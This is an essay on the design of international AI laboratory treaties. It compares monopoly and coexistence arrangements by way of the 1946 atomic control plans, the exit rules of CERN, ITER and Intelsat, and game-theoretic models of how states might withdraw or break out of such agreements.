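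The NPT allows Japan's plutonium. Iraq also belonged to the treaty, but it ran an undeclared enrichment program in the 1980s, which was a violation however Iraq meant to use the uranium. North Korea used its capacity as leverage. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. A state that only hedges wants its capacity in case the agreement fails, whereas a state that seeks leverage uses it to extract concessions while the agreement still holds. The same reactor can serve both purposes, and a new government may change the purpose without physically altering the reactor.

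Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that states get the most leverage from a middling level of nuclear capability. Nobody believes a state's threat to build a bomb if it has too little capability, or its promise to stop if it has too much. Similarly, if a state could finish a forbidden AI model in two months, its partners would doubt any assurance it gave them.

An AI treaty would have to specify how much capacity members may keep. Under Forethought's draft, a national team could stay in practice by training models below the licensing threshold. Chips for running existing models are a harder case, because every modern economy needs them and inspectors cannot tell whether a government also wants them as a hedge. If the treaty left these limits vague, one member's hedge would look like the start of a violation to another.

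Forethought also describes how other democracies could use AI capacity as leverage over the United States. They could threaten to build their own "Airbus for AGI", or buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in an international project. These threats would work best before the project began. After joining, they would have stopped frontier training at home, so they would have less leverage just when they needed the United States to keep its promises.

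### Membership as a hedge

Goldstein and Salib's proposal suggests instead that membership is itself the hedge. A state keeps a national program to avoid falling behind, and a state with access to the world's best laboratory cannot be behind. They argue that AI suits sharing because models are "non-rivalrous" (one country's use of a model leaves no less for another) and cost almost nothing to copy. They also expect American and Chinese researchers to learn from one another inside the laboratory. Companies normally try to prevent such leaks, but here the leaks would help both countries stay level.

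This is a strong argument for as long as the laboratory works. If it collapsed, some of the protection would last. The United States and China would each still have a version of the latest model and about half of the chips for running it, so neither would have an immediate advantage. The balance would then depend on who could resume training sooner. A country that had the training centre on its territory, or that got more of the staff back, might pull ahead within months.

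Expulsion would be worse, because the laboratory would continue without the expelled member. The last model that member received would match the frontier on the day it left and fall further behind with every new release. The others might not need to expel it, since they could delay its access or give it an inferior version. Membership therefore protects a state quite well against outsiders but poorly against its fellow members, who in a US-China laboratory would include its main rival.

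Under Forethought's design, an expelled member would have even less. The project would split its encrypted model weights among the founders, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed, so a founder that left would have only a useless fragment. Giving each member a full copy would be a better hedge, but it would also put a member in a better position to attempt a breakout.

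Goldstein and Salib would let national laboratories continue, so membership would not have to provide all of a state's security, as it would in a monopoly. A state that closed its program because of their argument would be betting that the international laboratory would survive and that the other members would keep sharing its models.

### An unequal sacrifice

A monopoly would impose the same rule on every member, but some would give up far more than others. Canada or Italy would have little to close, while the United States and China would have to close the world's two leading national programs, and the United States would also give up its lead.

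Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier AI already face a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". A country that buys American or Chinese systems becomes dependent on suppliers who could copy its sensitive data, worsen the terms of trade or cut off service. If it avoids these systems, it risks becoming economically and militarily weaker than countries that use them. Open models only partly solve this problem, because their licences can restrict how countries use them. Abecassis and colleagues note, for example, that Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military applications.

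A mid-sized country could try to build a national champion instead, but Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any could sustain one without something like a war economy. They project that hardware for a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Countries can save money by pooling because a training run costs the same however many people later use the model. Ten countries that share a training run can each pay a tenth of its cost, although each still pays to operate the model at home.

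For these countries the argument for a hedge is fairly weak. A program that cannot reach the frontier offers limited protection, and a country gives up little by closing it if the United States and China close theirs too. A mid-sized country might even gain capacity by joining, because its engineers would get experience they could not get at home. Abecassis and colleagues say that the partnership they propose would leave members with skilled people, good datasets and useful infrastructure even if it never reached the frontier.

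However, a country would keep much of the gain only while it remained a member. If it built its hospitals and ministries around the laboratory's models and then lost access, it would again have to choose between dependency and weakness, and it would have more to lose from either. Abecassis and colleagues warn that latecomers risk lasting weakness as the barriers to entry rise. Countries that matter to the chip supply have another kind of hedge. Forethought lists refusing to supply chipmaking machines among the threats that could bring the United States into a joint project. The Netherlands could still make that threat after leaving, even if it had never trained a frontier model.

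The United States and China give up more than smaller members by closing their national programs, so they will want compensation, most likely votes and data centres. But the more of these they get, the more easily they can seize the laboratory or push a smaller member out.

### The plan of 1946

Governments have considered an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had joined Britain and Canada in calling for international control. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed a committee that appointed five consultants to work out a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In less than eight weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer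 and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors. Peaceful and military atomic work used many of the same mines and plants, so inspectors would have had to judge what each owner intended. The report warned that the danger of atomic war would remain very great as long as countries competed in this field.

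*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should do all the dangerous work itself. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Any national uranium mine would then be illegal, whatever its purpose, which would make violations much easier to recognise. The report left safer work to individual countries under licence. They could run research reactors, make medical isotopes and eventually build power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or contaminated to make it unsuitable for bombs. The Authority would study explosives partly so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made some permitted activity dangerous.

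Barnard and colleagues saw that such a monopoly could collapse, or that a host country could seize its plants. The existing plants and the bomb laboratory were all in the United States, so other countries could only trust American intentions or start secret programs. The Authority also couldn't defend a plant against the country around it, since a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They therefore wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could take over those on theirs, and no country would gain a decisive lead. Each host would in effect have a hedge, which the Authority would own and operate until a country broke the agreement.

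The plan was also supposed to delay any country that seized a plant. The Authority would keep its stockpiles small and design its plants to be as hard to misuse as possible. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that a country would need a year or more after seizing a plant to make enough bombs to affect a war. Wu quotes a member of the group who imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to seize a plant. While the ruler spent a year making a bomb, the other members would go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft would attack the plant first.

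The United States would have kept a hedge while the Authority was being set up. It would have released information in stages, and the plan set no date for it to stop making bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assures American readers that their country would be in "a favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition, because it would still have the plants. Acheson's committee had insisted that the report discuss these stages. One member, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, argued that the United States had sent its soldiers home and depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. According to Wu, the consultants added the discussion reluctantly because they feared it would signal distrust.

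### Baruch's changes and the Soviet objections

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946 after making several changes. Mining interests had objected to international ownership of mines, so Baruch proposed a vaguer "dominion" over raw materials. He had less faith in denaturing than the consultants did and put more weight on free access for inspectors.

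His most controversial change concerned punishment. Baruch thought that a plan which only gave warning was too weak, and he put the warning time at three months to a year, with new technology likely to shorten it. If other governments needed six months to respond, the consultants' estimate would leave them a margin of at least six months, but Baruch's lower figure would make them three months too late. He therefore wanted swift punishment for violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to prevent it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were in "effective operation" and the punishments in place, according to the text in Evatt's message to his government, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. (Evatt was Australia's foreign minister.)

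The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, responded on 19 June by proposing the reverse order. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have outlawed atomic weapons first and required states to destroy their bombs within three months, leaving negotiators to work out the controls separately. Gromyko refused to give up the veto. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because the Authority would interfere in countries' internal affairs. The Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections but not permanent inspectors on its territory.

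Each government was asking the other to give up its hedge first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb program while the United States still had bombs. The Soviets wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building any. Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm. At the end of 1946, the UN commission approved a report based mostly on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks continued without result until November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet test.

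The commitment problem fits these events well, but other explanations do too. The Soviet papers in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Wu thinks that American officials also overestimated how long their monopoly would last, and so felt able to insist on their terms. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, says that Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned them that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most.

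### From atomic plants to AI laboratories

Because the Authority never existed, nobody knows whether spreading its plants would have deterred a seizure. The idea would probably work less well for AI. A country that seized a plutonium plant would have needed a year to make a useful number of bombs, whereas one that seized a data centre might find a finished model inside and use it the same day. The seizure would be just as obvious, but the other members would have much less time to respond. A member that copied the weights without seizing the data centre might give no warning at all.

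Copying also makes it easier to give members equal protection. The Authority would have needed years to build matching plants in several countries, while an AI laboratory could send every member its latest model in an afternoon. But each copy would be another that a spy could steal or a government could misuse.

The 1946 plan also relied on a technical boundary between safe and dangerous work, and that boundary proved doubtful. Wu wrote that, twenty-five years later, nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice, and prospectors had found uranium in places where the planners had not expected it. The computing thresholds in AI treaties could fail similarly as better methods make smaller training runs more dangerous. Barnard and colleagues had at least planned for the boundary to move by giving their Authority the research staff to notice when it did. A joint AI laboratory could do the same,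 though its members would have to trust it to report discoveries that might weaken its case for a monopoly.

The starting positions also differ. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and it was asking the Soviet Union to stop before catching up. The United States and China both have working frontier programs today, so they could close them in matching steps without either having to accept the other's monopoly in the meantime. But each would give up far more than the Soviet Union would have in 1946, and each would want to know how soon it could restore its program.

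## What a departing member can take from a joint laboratory

How soon a departing state could restore its own program depends partly on what it could take from the joint laboratory. Arms control treaties offer little guidance because their members own nothing together. The members of a laboratory would have trained models, paid for data centres and sent researchers to work together, and someone would have to decide who keeps what. The nearest precedents are the treaties behind CERN, Intelsat and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction.

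### Exit terms at CERN, ITER and Intelsat

The table below draws on CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006, Official Journal of the European Union), and two linked Intelsat agreements of 1971. JAXA, Japan's space agency, publishes the withdrawal article of the main Intelsat agreement, and the Government of Malta publishes the operating agreement, which covers money and inventions.

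| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest notice | Seven years after the treaty took effect | Ten years after the treaty took effect | Any time |
| Length of notice | Until the end of the following financial year | Until the end of the following financial year | Three months, without a vote |
| Debts that survive | A share of long-term liabilities such as pensions | The full share of construction costs, and of decommissioning if the reactor is operating | A share of investments approved before the notice |
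| Money back | None | None | The value of the member's investment share |
| Inventions | CERN publishes its results | The leaver keeps its licences | The leaver keeps rights it has already acquired |
| Special rule for the host | None | The host party may not withdraw | None |

CERN and ITER depend on huge machines that members must pay for long before they produce results, so both treaties bar members from leaving in the early years. ITER's negotiators had a recent example of a member leaving early, since the United States left the design phase in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003. The notice periods are also longer than they look. CERN's financial year is the calendar year, so a member that gave notice in January 2027 would stay for almost two more years, while one that gave notice that December would stay for just over one.

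CERN's largest surviving debt is to its staff, at about 7 billion Swiss francs for pensions and 3 billion for health insurance, according to the CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners*. CERN's management presented a paper titled *The obligations of CERN Member States in the event of withdrawal* (2012). That year the Council, in which the member states vote, clarified that each member's contributions must cover its share of such liabilities, according to the CERN Staff Association's *TREF of 13th November 2025* (2025). The share of a country that pays a tenth of the budget would be about 1 billion francs.

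Yugoslavia and Spain left CERN in the 1960s, and Spain rejoined in 1983. The two countries lost their place in the experiments, but their physicists could still read about the discoveries because CERN's convention requires it to publish its results.

Intelsat treated a departing member more like an investor selling shares. The member lost its votes on the day it gave notice, paid its part of any investments already approved, and received the value of its stake in instalments with interest. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the first agreements, in 1964, disallowed regional satellite systems, while the later ones included a procedure for setting them up. Members then had less need to leave, because a government that wanted its own satellites could have them and keep its seat.

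### Which terms would suit an AI laboratory

The rules on debts would transfer most easily. An AI laboratory would sign large contracts for chips and electricity years ahead, and a member that voted for an order should have to pay its share even if it leaves.

Intelsat's rule, which ends a departing member's votes when it gives notice, would also be useful. Under CERN's terms, a departing member may sit on the Council for up to two years after giving notice. In an AI laboratory, it could use that time to delay decisions and collect research for its own program. The founders could end its access to new research on the day of the notice too, though a government that expected this would collect what it wanted beforehand.

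A long lock-in is harder to justify. Ten years is less than a third of ITER's planned 35-year life, but the transformer did not exist ten years ago. Few governments would promise to stay that long in a field that changes so fast, and a promise of two or three years would protect the other members only briefly.

A refund could pay for a rival program, a risk that Intelsat did not face. Suppose the members value their laboratory at $1 trillion and a country with a 2 per cent share leaves. It would be owed $20 billion, almost exactly what Abecassis and colleagues expect the hardware for a leading computing cluster to cost in 2028. Paying in instalments would reduce the risk, particularly if the members could stop payments when the country began a forbidden training run.

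Of ITER's terms, those on inventions would transfer worst to an AI laboratory. The ITER organisation owns what its staff invent, but must give every member an irrevocable, royalty-free licence for fusion research, and the licence survives withdrawal. This is fairly safe because a country with a licence still has to build a reactor. Model weights, however, are already the finished product. If an AI laboratory adopted ITER's rule and gave its members copies of the weights, a country could leave with the right to use the latest model forever and everything it needed to run it except the chips.

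Ending a country's licence when it leaves would not help much if it kept its copy of the model weights. The other members could demand that it delete the weights, but they could never be sure that it had deleted every copy. The founders therefore have to decide who physically holds the weights, as well as who owns them. Under Forethought's plan, a departing member would have neither the right to use the models nor a usable copy.

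### Methods and staff

A researcher who goes home takes knowledge of which ideas worked, which failed and why. The annex to the ITER agreement counts know-how as intellectual property only if it has been documented, so what people merely remember is outside the rules.

ITER's staffing rules would also spread that knowledge if an AI laboratory copied them. Appointments last up to five years, members may send their own personnel, and the organisation tries to distribute posts roughly in proportion to contributions. After a decade, every large contributor would have former staff at home who knew how to build frontier models.

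The laboratory could limit what each researcher sees, but this would slow the research and annoy the researchers. It could also require a waiting period before former staff join another project, but this would depend on courts in the researcher's home country, and a government that had just left the laboratory would have little reason to enforce it. CERN and ITER forbid their staff to take instructions from governments but cannot stop them from resigning. Some researchers might refuse to go home. A departing state could offer them money, appeal to their patriotism, or threaten to forbid its citizens to work for the laboratory. Forethought lists that threat among the ways allies could pressure the United States.

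Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. The original Intelsat similarly hired contractors for its satellites and normally let them keep ownership of their inventions. The project would own its models, but the companies' employees would still know best how to make the next one, and most of them would probably work in the United States.

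### The host-state problem

A member that leaves normally loses the use of the laboratory, but a departing host state may be able to take control of it, because the buildings stand on its territory, its police control the roads, and its companies supply the electricity. Intelsat mostly avoided this problem because its satellites were in orbit, although an American company, COMSAT, managed them for the first fifteen years.

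CERN's convention lets its host states, Switzerland and France, leave on the same terms as any other member. The Council can move the organisation's seat by a two-thirds majority, but only to a place where CERN already has another laboratory. ITER's host party is Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community, and the ITER agreement gives it no right to withdraw. An EU decision in the EUR-Lex legal database refers to Euratom's "special responsibilities" for completing the project on time.

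An AI laboratory could adopt ITER's ban on the host leaving, which would at least make it clear that a host that left was breaking the treaty. But ITER can rely on the ban partly because France would gain little by taking the reactor, which is an experiment that will produce no electricity for sale, needs parts and specialists from the other members, and will leave radioactive waste. When the project ends, the organisation will hand the reactor to France, along with a fund to pay for dismantling it. If an AI laboratory copied that provision, the host would inherit the data centres, and so might want the project to end.

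A host can also use its control of the site without leaving. At ITER, Euratom must provide the land, cooling water and a power connection that can deliver up to 500 megawatts in pulses. French safety and licensing law applies on the site, and the Council needs Euratom's agreement for decisions about it. These arrangements are sensible for a nuclear reactor, but the host of an AI laboratory could use similar arrangements to delay a permit or interrupt the power supply during a dispute.

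The members could not simply keep the host's security services out. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. The laboratory would probably need the host government to help guard the weights against foreign spies, even though that government would also be the best placed to seize them.

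### Forethought's three safeguards

Forethought's study of Intelsat left open whether members could enforce their commitments once one of them had gained a decisive strategic advantage. Its later proposal tries to make a seizure by the United States less rewarding by placing half of the project's computing capacity outside the United States, giving all nine founding members access to kill switches in the data centres, and dividing the encrypted weights among them.

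**Data centres abroad.** If the United States took over the sites on its territory, the other founders would still have half of the project's capacity, much as the planners of 1946 wanted several countries to have atomic plants. But the United States would have far more computing power, because it could add the seized chips to those that American companies already own, roughly 14 million H100-equivalents by the estimate above.

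The draft treaty also allows a single founding country to host the other half. If that country were Canada, it would have the same temptation as the first host to seize its share. Dividing the half equally among the eight other founders would leave each with about a sixteenth of the total, too little to be worth seizing. But the project would then have at least nine sites to protect from spies, and any host could disrupt the work by closing a site.

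A kill switch that disables the chips would stop the host from using the data centres it had seized. The threat to use it is fairly credible, because the other members would already have lost those data centres and would give up little by destroying them. But the switch would not recover weights that the host had copied, or affect chips elsewhere. The host would also have plenty of time to find and disconnect the switches before it seized the data centres.

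The proposal does not settle whether one government could use the switches alone. If it could, New Zealand could stop the whole project over an unrelated quarrel, and a hacker or a false alarm in any of nine capitals might do the same. If several governments had to agree, such shutdowns would be less likely, but the host could prevent a shutdown by persuading a few of them to wait. In either case, a member that gives notice should lose its access to the switches at once, so that it cannot threaten to shut down a laboratory it no longer belongs to.

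Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept kill switches. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only those. This gives small members much less power to disrupt the project but also weakens the protection. If ownership of the chips followed the founders' equity, the eight other founders together could destroy only 15 per cent of the chips, and the United States could keep running its own 52 per cent.

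**Split weights.** Forethought suggests dividing the weights with Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. In a simple version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each participant knows one other point on the line. Any two participants can draw the line and find the secret, but one participant alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six participants, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

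With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, decrypting the weights would take any six of the nine key shares. The United States would have more than half the votes in the project but only one key share, which should stop it from using a stored copy of the model by itself. But the weights have to be in usable form while the model is training or answering questions, so a government that seized a running data centre might find working weights there. Special hardware can make them harder to extract. Forethought proposes splitting the key only "if technically feasible".

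The split also lets four founders block decryption of a model, even if they hold only 7 or 8 per cent of the equity. They could use this power to win concessions whenever the project needed to load the model at a new site. Six founders could decrypt the model without the United States and run it in the data centres outside American territory. American negotiators would surely notice that an arrangement protecting the smaller members from an American seizure would also help those members seize the model themselves.

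If four founders left with their shares and the project had not issued new ones, the remaining five could not decrypt their own model. The treaty would need a rule for issuing new shares before each departure and destroying the old ones.

### The same withdrawal by a host and by another member

Suppose ten countries run a monopoly laboratory with 2 million H100-equivalents. Country A hosts half of them, a few other members host the rest, and Country B hosts none. The staff includes 3,000 researchers, including 1,500 citizens of A and 150 citizens of B. The laboratory has just finished one model and is halfway through training the next at its site in A. It splits its weights as Forethought proposes and settles accounts with departing members as Intelsat did. B has a 5 per cent share.

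The table lists what A would have the day after leaving, and what B would have if B left instead. In each case, the departing member gives lawful notice, leaves when the notice period ends, and does not let the others remove anything from its territory.

| | If A, the host, leaves | If B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million H100-equivalents, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about a month | None from the laboratory, only those it kept at home |
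| Finished model | A working copy if the site was running the model, otherwise an encrypted file and one share | One share, useless alone |
| Model in training | The half-trained weights | Nothing |
| Staff and methods | Up to 1,500 researchers, already near the site, and any records there | Up to 150 researchers, if they come home |
| Money | A claim for its share, which the others would set against what it took | A claim for 5 per cent of the laboratory's value, less its part of earlier commitments |
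| Left to the other members | 1 million H100-equivalents, an encrypted copy of the finished model and the remaining staff | Nearly everything |

Country A could continue the interrupted training run almost at once. Country B would have to assemble chips, buildings and a team, starting with little more than its returning researchers and a promise of money. This difference could exist even if both countries had signed the same treaty, given the same notice and behaved equally well as members.

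If the other members used their kill switches on A's last night as a member, A would lose the chips but keep the buildings, the power supply and most of its researchers. Once it had bought new chips, it might need only about three months to install them. The other members would lose half of their own laboratory and, unless they had stored a recent copy of the unfinished model elsewhere, all progress on it.

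In Goldstein and Salib's laboratory, a non-host country would lose much less by leaving, because each government would already have its own version of every model and the chips to run it. If China left, it would lose only the laboratory's future models, and its researchers would bring home what they had learned from their American colleagues.

Neither government would need the other's permission to run a finished model, so no minority could block its use, but neither government could stop the other from misusing it. The host-state problem would remain for the training computers, whose location Goldstein and Salib do not specify. If they were all in one country, the other country could leave with the current model, but it would have to build a new site or convert the chips it used for running models before it could train the next one.

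## The cost of leaving under each design

A state considering withdrawal has to weigh the lead it might gain against what it would lose, and both depend on the laboratory's design. The simple rule below illustrates this comparison with invented numbers. It does not come from any treaty or published model.

### A rule for the decision

A government leaves if

*E > R + A + T + F*

All the terms are measured in months of lead over rivals. If a government would give up three months of lead to avoid a trade ban, the ban counts as a loss of three months.

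- *E* is the expected lead, or how far ahead of its best rival the state would end up, averaged over the ways its departure could go. An even chance of a six-month lead or no lead gives 3. If the state would end up behind, *E* is negative.
- *R* is the money and staff needed to rebuild a frontier program. The delay counts in *E*.
- *A* is the value of access to the joint laboratory (its models, profits and votes), minus the contributions the state would no longer pay.
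- *T* is the cost of lost trade and chips.
- *F* is the risk of forcible disruption: the chance that others sabotage or attack the new program, multiplied by the damage they would do.

The rule gives the same value to every month of lead. But a month could matter much more when AI is close to improving itself, and that changes some of the results below.

### How far ahead a departing state would get

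If a state restarts in secret and its rivals follow as soon as they notice, then

*lead = months hidden + rivals' restart time − its own restart time*

Suppose the members of a monopoly have all closed their own programs, each would need 18 months to restart, and the joint laboratory closes when any member leaves. If one state secretly prepares for six months before leaving, it finishes restarting 12 months after its departure and the others finish 18 months after it, so the state that left leads by six months.

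Under coexistence with a cap, both sides have working laboratories, which might need three months to complete a forbidden training run. If the other side notices after one month and starts its own run, the state that broke the cap leads by one month.

Detection within one month may be optimistic under coexistence, since a working national laboratory can hide a forbidden training run, while under a monopoly any large training cluster is suspicious. But slow detection matters less under coexistence, because rivals can restart sooner. Once a state openly uses its new model, its rivals know about it and can start their own work, so even a lead gained in secret cannot exceed the time they need to restart. That limit is three months in the capped example and 18 months in the monopoly whose laboratory has closed.

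In most cases, a monopoly's laboratory would stay open after one member left, and the remaining members would already have what the departing state was trying to build. Suppose the state needs 18 months of work to reproduce what the laboratory knew on the day the state lost access. If it prepares secretly for six months before the others expel it, it will need another 12 months to finish, and the laboratory will have moved 12 months further ahead by then. If it instead gives notice and starts only after leaving, it will end up 18 months behind.

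The table shows how the rule applies to a state that has one of the two leading national programs, or had one before it joined.

| Case | *E* | *R* | *A* | *T* | *F* | Total cost | *E* minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, laboratory continues without the state | −12 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 15 | −27 |
| Monopoly, laboratory closes and everyone restarts | 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 11 | −5 |
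| Monopoly, host seizes the whole laboratory | 18 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | +12 |
| Coexistence with a cap | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Coexistence without a cap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Under coexistence, a state loses little by leaving because it already has its own laboratory, models for its hospitals and companies, and a supply of chips. It also gains little, because its rivals have them too. Without a cap, a state that leaves breaks no promise about its own program, so the others have no breach to punish. If its contributions cost more than the laboratory's models are worth to it, *A* becomes negative and the state leaves, but the others lose only a contributor.

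Leaving costs much more under a monopoly, and a state that isn't the host also falls far behind while the joint laboratory keeps working. The cost of 15 then hardly affects the decision, because no government would accept even a small cost to leave if leaving put it 12 months behind.

### When the result reverses

The most obvious exception is the host state. If it could seize everything, the other states would have to restart from nothing, and it would gain an 18-month lead in exchange for losing 6 months. If the other states still had a working half of the laboratory elsewhere, the host's lead would be close to zero and the seizure would no longer be worthwhile.

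The result can also reverse if the laboratory closes, which might happen because its members quarrel, use their kill switches, or have signed a treaty that releases everyone when one state leaves. In the table, a state that leaves still loses more than it gains if this happens, but only by five months. A state that could hide its preparations for 12 months would gain more than it lost. So would one that hid them for six months, if the other members were too busy restarting their own programs to punish it, because its losses would fall from 11 months to five. Under coexistence with a cap, no amount of secrecy would make leaving worthwhile, because the state would lose five months and its lead could never exceed three.

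That last result depends on how quickly governments act. The examples assume that rivals start work on the day they notice the breach. If they spent five months arguing about the evidence, the state that broke the cap would lead by six months at a cost of 5, and it would gain by leaving. Under coexistence, the national laboratories deter a departure only if their governments are ready to use them.

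A laboratory that deliberately goes slowly, as many advocates want, could also lose its lead. Suppose it moves at half speed and a member leaves openly. The state takes 18 months to rebuild, while the laboratory makes nine months' worth of progress. If the state then works at full speed, it closes the gap by half a month each month and overtakes the laboratory three years after leaving. The laboratory could prevent this by speeding up, but that would mean giving up some of the caution that was its purpose.

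A slow leader is safer in Gan's model, because the follower's own research runs at only about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. The leader can stay ahead by using about 0.9 per cent of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. If it uses 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. But the follower is this slow because Gan assumes a 12-month catch-up time. A country with a strong research tradition and its own new ideas might do much better.

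### Schelling's race to rearm

The economist Thomas Schelling examined a similar problem in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1962). Countries that abolished their weapons by treaty would still know how to make them, so they could race to rearm. Whether a disarmed world stayed stable would therefore depend on how governments expected that race to go. Each would have a reason to start first if a small head start could win the race, but they could all safely wait if a head start gained little.

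Schelling returned to the argument in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). Switzerland, he wrote, doesn't really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Similarly, the useful question about a disarmed country is how many weapons it could make, and how soon. Schelling expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans for rapid rearmament and lists of rivals' nuclear facilities to attack. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote, and the urge to strike first would dominate.

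Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) excerpts, considers a race to rearm in which one side is faster. That side would expect to dominate its opponent, whether the race took days or months. A war might then consist mostly of each side protecting its own nuclear facilities and trying to destroy the other's, perhaps with saboteurs or ordinary explosives.

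An AI monopoly would resemble Schelling's disarmed world, except that its members would jointly own a working lab. Under coexistence, each member would keep its own lab. Under either design, a founder should ask, as Schelling did of rearmament, how soon each member could finish a dangerous model after a breakdown and whether finishing first would give it a decisive advantage.

Several writers replied that Schelling had made a disarmed world sound too nervous. Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, accepts that possible rearmament could destabilise a crisis, but thinks it could also add stability, because each country would know that if it rushed to rearm, others might follow. Sagan also expects stronger enforcement in a disarmed world. Some leaders today tolerate a small new arsenal because they trust their own large one to deter its use, and without it they would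 take cheating more seriously. Sagan quotes the British official Michael Quinlan's objection that deterrence through possible rearmament relies on worldwide, far-sighted wisdom, and answers that a world of many nuclear arsenals relies on it even more.

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) questions whether the first few bombs would be worth so much. He argues that burning cities has not won wars and that a handful of bombs is poorly suited to defeating armies. Governments that had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons would presumably have accepted this already, and would have improved their relations and prepared a conventional response to violations. They would weigh the costs before rearming, so they may be able to resist the urge to strike first.

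Both replies are weaker for AI. A model that does AI research could lengthen its owner's lead, whereas a few atomic bombs in 1950 could not build more bombs. Governments might close their AI programs because they fear the technology's power, in which case they would be unlikely to think that being first is worth little. Sagan's point about enforcement applies best to a monopoly. A member that had closed its own program would be alarmed by a rival's small violation, while a member with a strong laboratory might be complacent about it.

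### Whether ready capacity deters exit

Two models of AI agreements support Sagan's idea that states deter one another by being able to follow. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that rely on AI chips with a built-in security processor. The processor can report how the owner uses the chip or block forbidden uses. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and suppose that any violation, once detected, starts an unrestricted race. A state has no reason to violate the agreement if

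*U × (1 − D) × W < 1*

Here *U* is the value of winning the race, *D* is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for everyone, and *W* is the violator's chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie give 1.5 for *U* and 10 per cent for *D* as reasonable examples, which make the agreement stable as long as *W* is below 74 per cent. If *U* is 2 instead, the limit falls to about 56 per cent, and a violator with even a modest head start might have a better chance than that.

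They compare two kinds of agreement that closely resemble coexistence and monopoly. If the chips only report violations, every state can still redirect its computing power as soon as it learns of one, so the violator's chance of winning stays near 50 per cent. If the chips block forbidden training, violations are harder, but a state that gets around the block gains more because its rivals' chips are still restricted. The second kind of agreement could therefore be less stable despite its stronger controls.

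The same ready capacity makes a breakdown more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie warn that if an agreement based on reporting collapsed, everyone could turn large stocks of chips to forbidden work at once, and the resulting race would be very fast. In their formula, this danger raises *D* and so discourages violations, but that deterrent would help little if a violation happened anyway.

Aarne and Petrie's model has no outcome between victory and catastrophe, so it treats losing to a rival as equally bad as human extinction. They acknowledge that states would probably prefer conquest by other people to extinction. With that preference, losing a race is less bad and a violation is somewhat more tempting.

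In the baseline example of Gan's model, an agreement works only while a country has at least 6.89 months to act on a rival's secret advance. Gan assumes that the country can restart its own program immediately. If restarting takes time, the country loses that time from the 12 months the follower needs to catch up, so a restart can take at most about five months. A capped laboratory that needed three months to restart would be fast enough at the beginning of a pause but not a year later, because growing stocks of chips would have cut the follower's catch-up time to 8.61 months. A closed program that needed 18 months would never be fast enough. Under a monopoly, the joint laboratory would therefore have to provide the response, and its members would have to trust it to do so.

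Gan also finds that deterrence can work even when detection is far from certain. In the baseline, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2, and a race that both join only 1. A 32 per cent chance of detection in time is enough to make a breakout unattractive. But a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, so this chance of detection offers little protection against a leader who misjudges the odds or is willing to gamble.

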